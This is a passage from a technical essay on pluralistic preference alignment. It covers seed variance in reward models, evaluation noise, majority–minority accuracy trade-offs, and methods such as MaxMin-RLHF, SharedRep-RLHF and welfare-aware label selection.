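Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest test on language models in *Signal and Noise*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and scored them on many benchmarks. Benchmarks that varied more between the last checkpoints of one run also varied more across starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). This supports using late checkpoints to identify noisy scores. It doesn't show that scores vary as much between checkpoints as between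 runs, because R² would be just as high if separate runs always varied three times as much. The study also used only overall scores for knowledge, mathematics and code, so it doesn't show whether late checkpoints can identify noisy scores for groups.

There are reasons to doubt that comparing checkpoints from a single run would work for preference training. Ganesh and colleagues used epochs from long after their networks had stopped improving, but developers often fine-tune a language model for only one to three epochs, which leaves no such period. Many also lower the learning rate towards zero, which makes the last checkpoints similar even if separate runs differ widely. If a method clusters people only once, at the start, every checkpoint in that run uses the same clusters.

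Longer training doesn't necessarily reduce variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of one, the gap between ethnic groups varied 1.2 times as much across seeds. To test whether late checkpoints can stand in for repeated runs, a researcher could train a preference model with several seeds and compare how much minority accuracy varies across runs with how much it varies across late checkpoints.

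### What repeated training does to reward models

Reward models trained in the same way can give the same response quite different scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan compared ten of them on RewardBench in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. Their paper *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) appears to describe the same ten models, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten models' scores for a preferred response typically had a standard deviation of about 2.

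Much of that is harmless because only differences between rewards matter, so the preferred response's lead over the rejected one is a better measure. The median variance of this lead was 1.38 for chat, 0.85 for safety and 0.01 for reasoning. How often the models disagree also depends on the lead's average size. If the lead on a chat comparison follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, about a fifth of the models would prefer the rejected response. Disagreement should be much rarer on reasoning, where answers are usually right or wrong.

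The ten models share one language model and differ only in the reward head, the final layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. Banerjee and colleagues trained the language model with one head, then added nine more, froze everything else and trained only the heads. Because the shared part doesn't vary, the ten models could disagree less than ten fully retrained models would. They could also disagree more, since this second stage lasted only half an epoch and some disagreement may be left over from the new heads' random starting weights.

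In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a paper about choosing which responses to label, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran the whole of preference training on an 8-billion-parameter model ten times, five with different seeds and five with the same seed. Runs with the same seed can still differ because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training. These are the standard deviations, on scores from 0 to 1.

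| Model and score | Five different seeds | Five runs with one seed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, average of four benchmarks | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Reward model, RewardBench 2 average | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Reward model, Safety | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Reward model, Ties | 0.072 | 0.008 |

For DPO, changing the seed affected overall scores no more than rerunning the same seed did, which is reassuring. The reward model's average score was also fairly steady, but its scores on individual domains varied several times as much. They varied most on Ties, where questions have several right answers.

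Repeating training with a single seed can also give false confidence. Five runs with seed 42 raised the Safety score by 0.546 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.006. Across five different seeds, the average gain was 0.453, so rerunning only seed 42 would have overstated the typical gain by about 0.09.

Melikidze and colleagues' results show that an average score can stay stable when training is repeated even if scores on individual types of task vary. They don't show how much a minority's accuracy would vary, because the scores are reported by type of task rather than by group of people, and a language model supplied the preference labels.

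*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) is more relevant to contested values. It measured how far models agreed with Democratic positions after training on data mixed in eleven proportions, and repeated the training with three seeds. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but its effect on later reinforcement learning depended on the model and the measure. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning adds randomness because the model trains on its own sampled responses, so two runs soon train on different text. If so, MaxMin-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning, may need more repeats than a method based on DPO.

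### Separating training variation from evaluation noise

Two runs can get different scores because the models differ or because the test is noisy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance. Let A(x, ε) be the result on question x, where ε stands for everything random about the model's answer, including the training seed. Then

$$\text{Var}[A] = \text{Var}_x\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[A]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_x\bigl(\text{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\bigr)$$

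The first term is data noise, which comes from sampling these questions and not others. The second is prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Retraining the model and testing it on the same questions reveals only prediction noise.

Take a minority accuracy of 60% measured on 200 comparisons. By the standard error formula, the sampling error is 3.5 points. If the spread across seeds is 3 points, the average of five runs has a training error of 3/√5, or 1.3 points. The squares of the two errors add up, which gives these totals, in percentage points:

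| Comparisons | Seeds | Sampling error | Training error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 50 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 800 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Going from five seeds to fifty barely reduces the uncertainty, because more seeds can't reduce the sampling error. Collecting 600 more votes from the minority reduces the uncertainty considerably. An error bar based only on the five seeds would be 1.3 points, about a third of the true uncertainty.

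This calculation treats the two errors as separate, but they overlap if many predictions flip between runs. Suppose every run is equally accurate in general but answers 60 of the 200 comparisons at random. Accuracy on this test set would still have a spread of 1.9 points across seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found this effect in networks trained until they stopped improving, where the variance in true accuracy was about a twentieth of the variance in test-set accuracy.

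A larger test set shows whether the spread in scores comes from sampling error or from real differences between models, because only sampling error shrinks as the test grows. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test of accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The sampling interval became nine times narrower, but the spread across seeds hardly changed, so the models really did differ. Training variation can exceed sampling error even on a fairly large test. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training variation was about twice the 3.4-point sampling error on a 1,000-item benchmark.

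When the model generates text, another check is to test the same model twice. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) did this for difficulty labels in mathematics in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* They trained a small language model with five seeds and called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of its attempts. They compared lists of hard problems by Jaccard similarity, the share of problems on either list that are on both. With 32 attempts per problem, lists from models trained with different seeds had a similarity of 0.751, while two lists from the same trained model, with fresh attempts, had a similarity of 0.798. Retesting one model produced 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained ones (0.202 against 0.249), so someone who compared only across seeds might have wrongly attributed all the disagreement to training.

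The same check would work for win rates, where both the responses and the judge's verdicts can vary. It adds little for accuracy on preference comparisons, because a reward model or DPO model gives practically the same scores each time. The evaluation noise in that accuracy comes from the choice of people and comparisons, so researchers have to estimate it by resampling them.

Chakma and colleagues also found that combining yes-or-no labels across seeds can change what the labels mean. With any single seed, 145 to 150 problems counted as hard but not hopeless. The published rule for combining five seeds left 74, because it dropped a problem if any run had earned no reward on it. A rule that dropped a problem only if all five runs had earned no reward on it left 228.

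A list of badly served people would have the same weakness. Suppose the list includes only people whose accuracy is below 50% in all five runs. Someone whose accuracy averages 50% would fall below that cut-off in about half of the runs, so they would make the list only about 3% of the time. It would be better to average each person's accuracy over the runs and then apply the cut-off once.

Comparing two methods on the same votes also reduces the noise, as Wang recommends. Suppose the new and old methods predict differently on 40 of the minority's 200 votes, and the new method is right on 25 of those and the old one on 15. The new method leads by 5 points, with a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with about 4.9 if each method had been tested on a different set of 200 votes. The lead could still easily be due to chance, even before accounting for variation between training seeds.

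### Where pluralistic methods may add variation

Methods that try to protect minorities often add steps to ordinary training, and some of these steps could make results less repeatable. Clustering is the clearest example. A procedure like the one MaxMin-RLHF uses to sort users can produce different clusters from different random starts. If users differ both in politics and in the answer length they prefer, one run may group them by politics and another by length.

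Suppose a political minority's accuracy is 70% in four runs and 55% in the fifth. The mean of 67% and standard deviation of 6.7 points don't show that four runs agreed and one was much worse, so researchers should report each run. They should also score the same people in every run, because "cluster 2" may have different members each time. In the experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the clustering sorted every user correctly, but the simulated groups had sharply different tastes, and random starting points matter least when tastes differ that much.

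Another possible source is switching between groups, because MaxMin-RLHF must estimate which group is worst off before each update. If two groups' true average rewards are 0.50 and 0.52, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the method picks the wrong group 39% of the time. This may do little harm, because a mistake matters least when the groups are nearly equal, and a group that misses out tends to fall behind and get the next update. This correction might even make worst-group accuracy more repeatable than under ordinary training.

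Reweighting makes training depend more on a few votes. If 900 comparisons come from the majority and 100 from a minority, giving both groups equal total weight makes each minority comparison count nine times as much as a majority comparison. The weighted average is then about as noisy as one based on 360 equally weighted comparisons instead of 1,000. A careless minority vote also has nine times the influence, and perhaps more if it comes near the end of training. Ganesh and colleagues found that the gap between groups still varied widely across runs with three methods designed to reduce it, including reweighting.

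Stability measured for ordinary DPO may therefore not carry over to pluralistic methods, though this doesn't show that they are less stable. An extra random step, for example, might make results vary more. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated both data selection and training, the reward model's score had a standard deviation of 0.025 with a selection method that involves random draws and 0.011 with one that doesn't.

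### How many seeds the papers report

Researchers have often neglected to repeat training. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis of 85 papers on language processing, which found risky uses of random seeds in more than half, including 24 that relied on one fixed seed. In work on preferences and groups, practice varies a lot.

| Study | Training runs per setting | Results by group of people |
|---|---|---|
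| Ramesh and colleagues, artificial groups | 20 | Yes |
| Ramesh and colleagues, opinions in five countries | 5 | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, American demographic groups | 1 | Yes, but with no spread |
| Melikidze and colleagues, general preferences | 5 | No |
| *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* | 3 | Agreement with one party's positions |
| Ginjala and colleagues, speech recognition | 6 | Yes |

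Five seeds are enough to reveal a very unstable method, but they give only a rough idea of the spread. If five runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.8 to 8.6 points, assuming the results are normally distributed. Ginjala and colleagues used six runs to estimate how many seeds a study needs, and they describe their estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

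Showing that one method is more stable than another is harder still. With five runs of each, the variance of one has to be more than six times that of the other for the difference to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The ratio for the two data-selection methods that Melikidze and colleagues tested is about five, just short of that threshold. Banerjee and colleagues used 80 reinforcement-learning runs per method, which is enough to detect a ratio of about 1.5. They found that results varied less between runs when training penalised changes to the model more heavily where the reward estimates were uncertain. Lower variance isn't necessarily better for users, because a model that training barely changes will also give similar results every time.

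Among the pluralistic methods, GR-IPO has the best evidence of repeatability on real opinions, because Ramesh and colleagues averaged its worst-group results over five seeds. But if all five runs used the same small set of test questions, repeating the training did not reduce the sampling error that comes from having so few questions.

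## Does serving minorities better cost the majority?

It has to if the model gives everyone the same answer and the groups want opposite ones. Suppose two groups judge the same comparisons, and the members of each group always agree among themselves. The two groups agree with each other on a share c of the comparisons. On the rest, any answer satisfies exactly one of them. If the model is right on a share t of the agreed comparisons, the groups' accuracies add up to

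$$a_{\text{maj}} + a_{\text{min}} = 2ct + (1-c)$$

In the five-person example, c is 60%, so the sum can't exceed 160%. The always-majority model reaches that limit by scoring 100% and 60%. From there, each point the dissenters gain lowers the majority's score by a point.

The same formula shows when the minority can gain without the majority losing. If the groups agree on nearly every comparison, neither can gain much at the other's expense. If the model still makes mistakes on comparisons where the groups agree, correcting them helps both. The limit doesn't apply to a model that receives the user's group as input, such as one trained with GR-DPO.

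### Plotting one group against the other

It helps to tell these cases apart if each method is plotted as a point, with majority accuracy on the horizontal axis and minority accuracy on the vertical axis. If one point lies above and to the right of another, its method is better for both groups, and there is no reason to use the other. The remaining points form a frontier, along which one group gains only if the other loses.

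For single-answer models in the five-person example, the best possible frontier is a straight line from (100, 60) to (60, 100). The imperfect model described earlier got 57 of the 60 unanimous comparisons right and sided with the majority on 24 of the 40 split ones, which puts it at (81, 73). If it had made the same choices on the split comparisons but got all the unanimous ones right, it would be at (84, 76). Both groups would gain three points because the three mistakes were on comparisons where they agree.

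Many claims that a method helps minorities without hurting the majority may describe this kind of improvement. It is worth having, but it doesn't show that the next improvement will also leave the majority no worse off. The plot compares methods fairly only if they were trained on the same mix of groups and tested on the same votes.

### SharedRep-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so a small group's reward model learns from very few comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated MaxMin-RLHF's small experiment on film reviews and varied the minority's share of the data. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The minority's results approached the majority's only once its share reached about 20%.

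Their explanation is that, with separate reward models, the error bound for group u is proportional to 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons from that group. If a group supplies 1% of the data, its bound is ten times as large as it would be if the group supplied all of the data.

SharedRep-RLHF therefore lets the groups share part of the reward model. If φ(x, y) is a list of features describing a prompt and response, group u's reward is

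$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot B\,w_u$$

The matrix B has K columns, which can stand for traits such as brevity or correctness, and the model learns it from everybody's comparisons. The K weights in w_u are non-negative, add up to 1, and are specific to group u. This resembles PAL's prototypes, but with a set of weights for each group instead of each person. The algorithm then deducts an amount for uncertainty from the estimated rewards and, like MaxMin-RLHF, trains the language model for whichever group is worst off.

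Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound for this model that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, however small the group. That can't be right as stated, because it would guarantee accurate weights even for a group that had cast no votes, and those weights can't be inferred from other people's votes. The proof measures each group's error on everyone's comparisons, although only the group's own comparisons constrain that error.

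It seems plausible that less has to be estimated from a small group's votes if the traits are already known, but even this weaker claim doesn't fully explain the experiments. They used two groups, and B had at least two columns, so it could hold each group's ideal parameters in a separate column. The best-fitting shared model would then make the same predictions as two separate models. I suspect the gains arise during training, because the majority's data shapes the shared layer before the model has fitted the minority's few comparisons.

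All the groups were simulated, with these preferences:

| Task | Language model | Majority wants | Minority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2 | Brevity | 70% positive tone, 30% brevity |
| School mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80% brevity, 20% correctness | 80% Socratic explanation, 20% correctness |
| Dialogue | TinyLlama-1.1B | 70% harmlessness, 30% helpfulness | Helpfulness only |

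The next table gives average scores by each group's own standard. Both methods in a row learned from the same mix of groups.

| Task and minority share | MaxMin: majority | MaxMin: minority | SharedRep: majority | SharedRep: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.445 | 0.590 | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 0.523 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.405 | 0.239 | 0.598 | 0.310 |
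| Mathematics, 10% | 0.574 | 0.194 | 0.587 | 0.293 |
| Mathematics, 15% | 0.538 | 0.317 | 0.530 | 0.277 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 0.522 | 0.296 | 0.599 | 0.270 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.119 | −0.038 | −0.329 | 0.017 |

SharedRep-RLHF was better for both groups on film reviews at every minority share tested, and on mathematics at minority shares of 1% and 10%. On mathematics at 15%, it was worse for both, though only slightly for the majority. On mathematics at 20%, and in the dialogue task, one group gained and the other lost. The method therefore looks most useful for very small minorities, which is what it was designed for.

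Win rates are less favourable to the majority. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each method's responses with those of a model trained on the groups' true scores. The minority gained most on mathematics at a 5% share, where its win rate rose from 4.9% with MaxMin-RLHF to 25.3% with SharedRep-RLHF, but the majority's fell from 30.4% to 9.5%. On film reviews, the majority's win rate fell at three of the four shares even though its average score rose. The researchers suggest that MaxMin-RLHF's higher win rates reflect a bias towards the majority. That may be so, but the majority is still worse off without that bias.

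Chance may also have played a part. On mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse when it made up 5% of the data (0.137) than when it made up 1% (0.239), which a shortage of data can't explain. The reported error margins are about 0.002, far smaller than that difference.

### Did earlier comparisons use the same mix?

Serving minorities better doesn't always make results worse for the majority. MaxMin-RLHF's reward models were apparently trained on an even mix of majority and minority data, so their lead over a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mix isn't a fair comparison. Against a single reward model trained on an even mix, the majority still did no worse, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of several points. MixDPO and ordinary DPO were trained on the same data, but MixDPO's reported gains across groups were in preference margins, not accuracy.

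SharedRep-RLHF's experiments rightly hold the mix fixed, but both of the methods compared aim to help the worst-off group, and the tables include no ordinary model trained on pooled votes. The results show that one egalitarian method can improve on another without hurting the majority, at least in average score. Without the ordinary model as a baseline, we can't tell what the majority gives up when a developer stops training for the average.

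### Choosing which votes to learn from

*Steerable cultural preference optimization* avoids the conflict between countries by giving each country its own reward model. A different tension remains, between votes that agree with a general-purpose "global" reward model and votes that contradict it. The method in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* starts by discarding most of the votes that the global model already predicts. It then gives each remaining vote the weight

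$$W = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \le 0 \\ e^{-g/\beta} & \text{if } g > 0 \end{cases}$$

where g is the global model's score for the response the person rejected minus its score for the one they chose, and β controls how steeply the weight falls. With β at 1, a vote counts 37% if the global model prefers the rejected response by 1 point, and 5% if it does so by 3 points. This reduces the influence of mistakes and extreme views, but it does the same to a sincere local preference that the global model strongly opposes.

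The following accuracies are for an older OpenAssistant reward model, averaged over seven countries in PRISM. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Training | All of the country's votes | Votes that contradict the global model | Votes that agree with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the global model itself) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| On all of the country's votes | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
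| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | about 92% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 36% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% | about 78% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | about 88% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives a clear frontier. The tuned version is slightly better than ordinary training on both kinds of vote, while the other versions gain on one and lose on the other. This trade-off probably arises because the reward model can't detect where local taste differs from the global model's, and careless votes make this harder. No conflict of interest forces it, since people from the same country cast both kinds of vote and a perfect model of one person could predict all of that person's choices.

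Filtering votes with the global model helped. In a separate test, it gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size with the same weighting. The benefit was much smaller with Tülu 3, a newer reward model. Its best version averaged 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training and 62.6% for no extra training.

A developer who is still collecting votes has to decide whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied this with simulated people whose choices a language model had predicted, sometimes wrongly. The developer could replace 20% of the predictions with true labels. For each person i, let U_i be 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition, picks labels to maximise

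$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

The weight w_i can be larger for members of a target group, and ρ sets how much extra priority goes to people whose labels are poor, with none at ρ = 1. At ρ = −5, with the small constant ε at 0.5, the same improvement counts about 59% more for someone with a U of 0.75 than for someone at 0.85. Since the true labels are unknown in advance, three other language models estimate where the errors are. The method then repeatedly picks the label with the largest estimated gain.

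These results are for one of the four main collections, with a random tenth of the people as the target group. The figures are averages of U in per cent, and the column for everyone else is again calculated.

| How the developer chose labels | Everyone | Target group | Everyone else | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.9 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 77.1 |
| At random | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
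| Welfare-aware, no special priority | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 87.5 |
| Welfare-aware, priority for the target group and the poorly served | 90.2 | 94.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 |

Looking for likely errors improved labels for every group in the table by about 5 points or more compared with random selection. Adding priorities then gained the target group another 3.7 to 4.1 points across the four collections, while everyone else lost about 0.6. The overall average fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 points because it includes the target group's gain. The worst-served tenth also did slightly worse in three of the four collections, despite the priority for poorly served people, because so many labels went to the target group.

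These figures measure the quality of the labels. When Ding and colleagues trained models on the labels with DPO, the priorities mattered much less. In the two collections where they varied the priorities, four settings gave results within 0.13 points of one another on each measure, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points. This may be because the target group was random, so its members shared no distinctive preferences for the model to learn. A group with shared and unusual preferences might gain more, but serving it might also harm others more.

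### Is lower toxicity a gain for minorities?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* that including more views makes models safer, which would mean there is no trade-off. Their main evidence is the comparison of merging methods described earlier, in which keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, averaged across seven language models. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

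Part of the difference may come from how majority voting works on this data. Each response had about three ratings on a five-point scale, so there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rating at random. Averaging also leaves only one label per response, yet it did nearly as well as keeping all the ratings. So most of the benefit didn't depend on a larger training set or on keeping outvoted ratings as separate examples.

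Lower toxicity is also weak evidence that minority preferences survived. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity, and the comparison of merging methods doesn't report accuracy for any group. A model could become less toxic by following one group's standards closely. Men in the study were less inclined than women to rate responses as toxic, and models trained on men's ratings were 0.035 more toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on women's. If some people are content with blunter answers, making the model less toxic may move it away from what they prefer. Ali and colleagues show that the way developers merge ratings affects safety. They would have to score the models against each group's own ratings to show that minorities benefited and the majority didn't lose.

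### What votes leave out

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much people care about an answer. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much less benefit a model can deliver when it learns only from votes. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the model delivers, in the worst case that fits the votes. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and 3 means the average benefit could have been three times as high.

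In the earlier example, three people slightly prefer A and two prefer B five times as strongly. If their gains are now 0.2 and 1, B does 3.3 times as much good in total. Whether B wins the vote depends on η, which measures how sharply choices respond to differences in benefit. At η = 5, the three choose B often enough that A gets only 44% of the votes, and B wins. At η = 10, they vote more consistently, picking A 88% of the time, and A wins with 53% of the votes despite doing less good.

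According to Halpern and colleagues, when η is large and nothing holds the model to its starting point, Bradley–Terry training has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most some multiple of η². Nash learning from human feedback achieves about η/2, the lowest possible for any method with one comparison per person. It skips the reward model and looks for the model whose responses do best in head-to-head votes against the toughest possible rival. If majorities run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the resulting model mixes the three responses. If one response beats all the others, the model always gives that one.

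In the five-person example, Nash learning would therefore give the majority answer every time. Although it has the best guarantee for average benefit, it would never give the dissenters the answer they prefer on the 40 split comparisons. More recent work, such as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), studies distortion at the level of groups.

Average benefit is only one possible goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits ranks the even response higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. So does a max–min rule, which ranks responses by the benefit to the worst-off person. A developer with only one comparison per person can't determine which response ranks higher under these rules, because people who are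 indifferent can produce the same data as people who are evenly divided.

A developer who knows who cast each vote and is willing to treat accuracy as a stand-in for benefit can easily compare the rules. Here are four single-answer models for the five-person example, each chosen by a different rule. All four get the 60 unanimous comparisons right.

| Rule | Split comparisons on which the model sides with the dissenters | Majority's accuracy | Dissenters' accuracy | Average over the five people |
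|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0 of 40 | 100% | 60% | 84% |
| Highest product of the five accuracies | 4 of 40 | 96% | 64% | 83.2% |
| Proportional: side with each camp according to its size | 16 of 40 | 84% | 76% | 80.8% |
| Max–min: best result for the worst served | 20 of 40 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

All four models are on the frontier, so none is better than another for both groups. More test data would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't settle which model to use, because the rules differ on how much accuracy the majority should give up for the dissenters. They differ even more when the minority is small. If the dissenters were 5 people in 100, the proportional rule would decide 2 of the 40 split comparisons in their favor, and the product rule none. The max–min rule would still decide 20 in their favor, lowering accuracy by 20 points for each of the 95 people in the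 majority and raising it by 20 points for each of the five dissenters.
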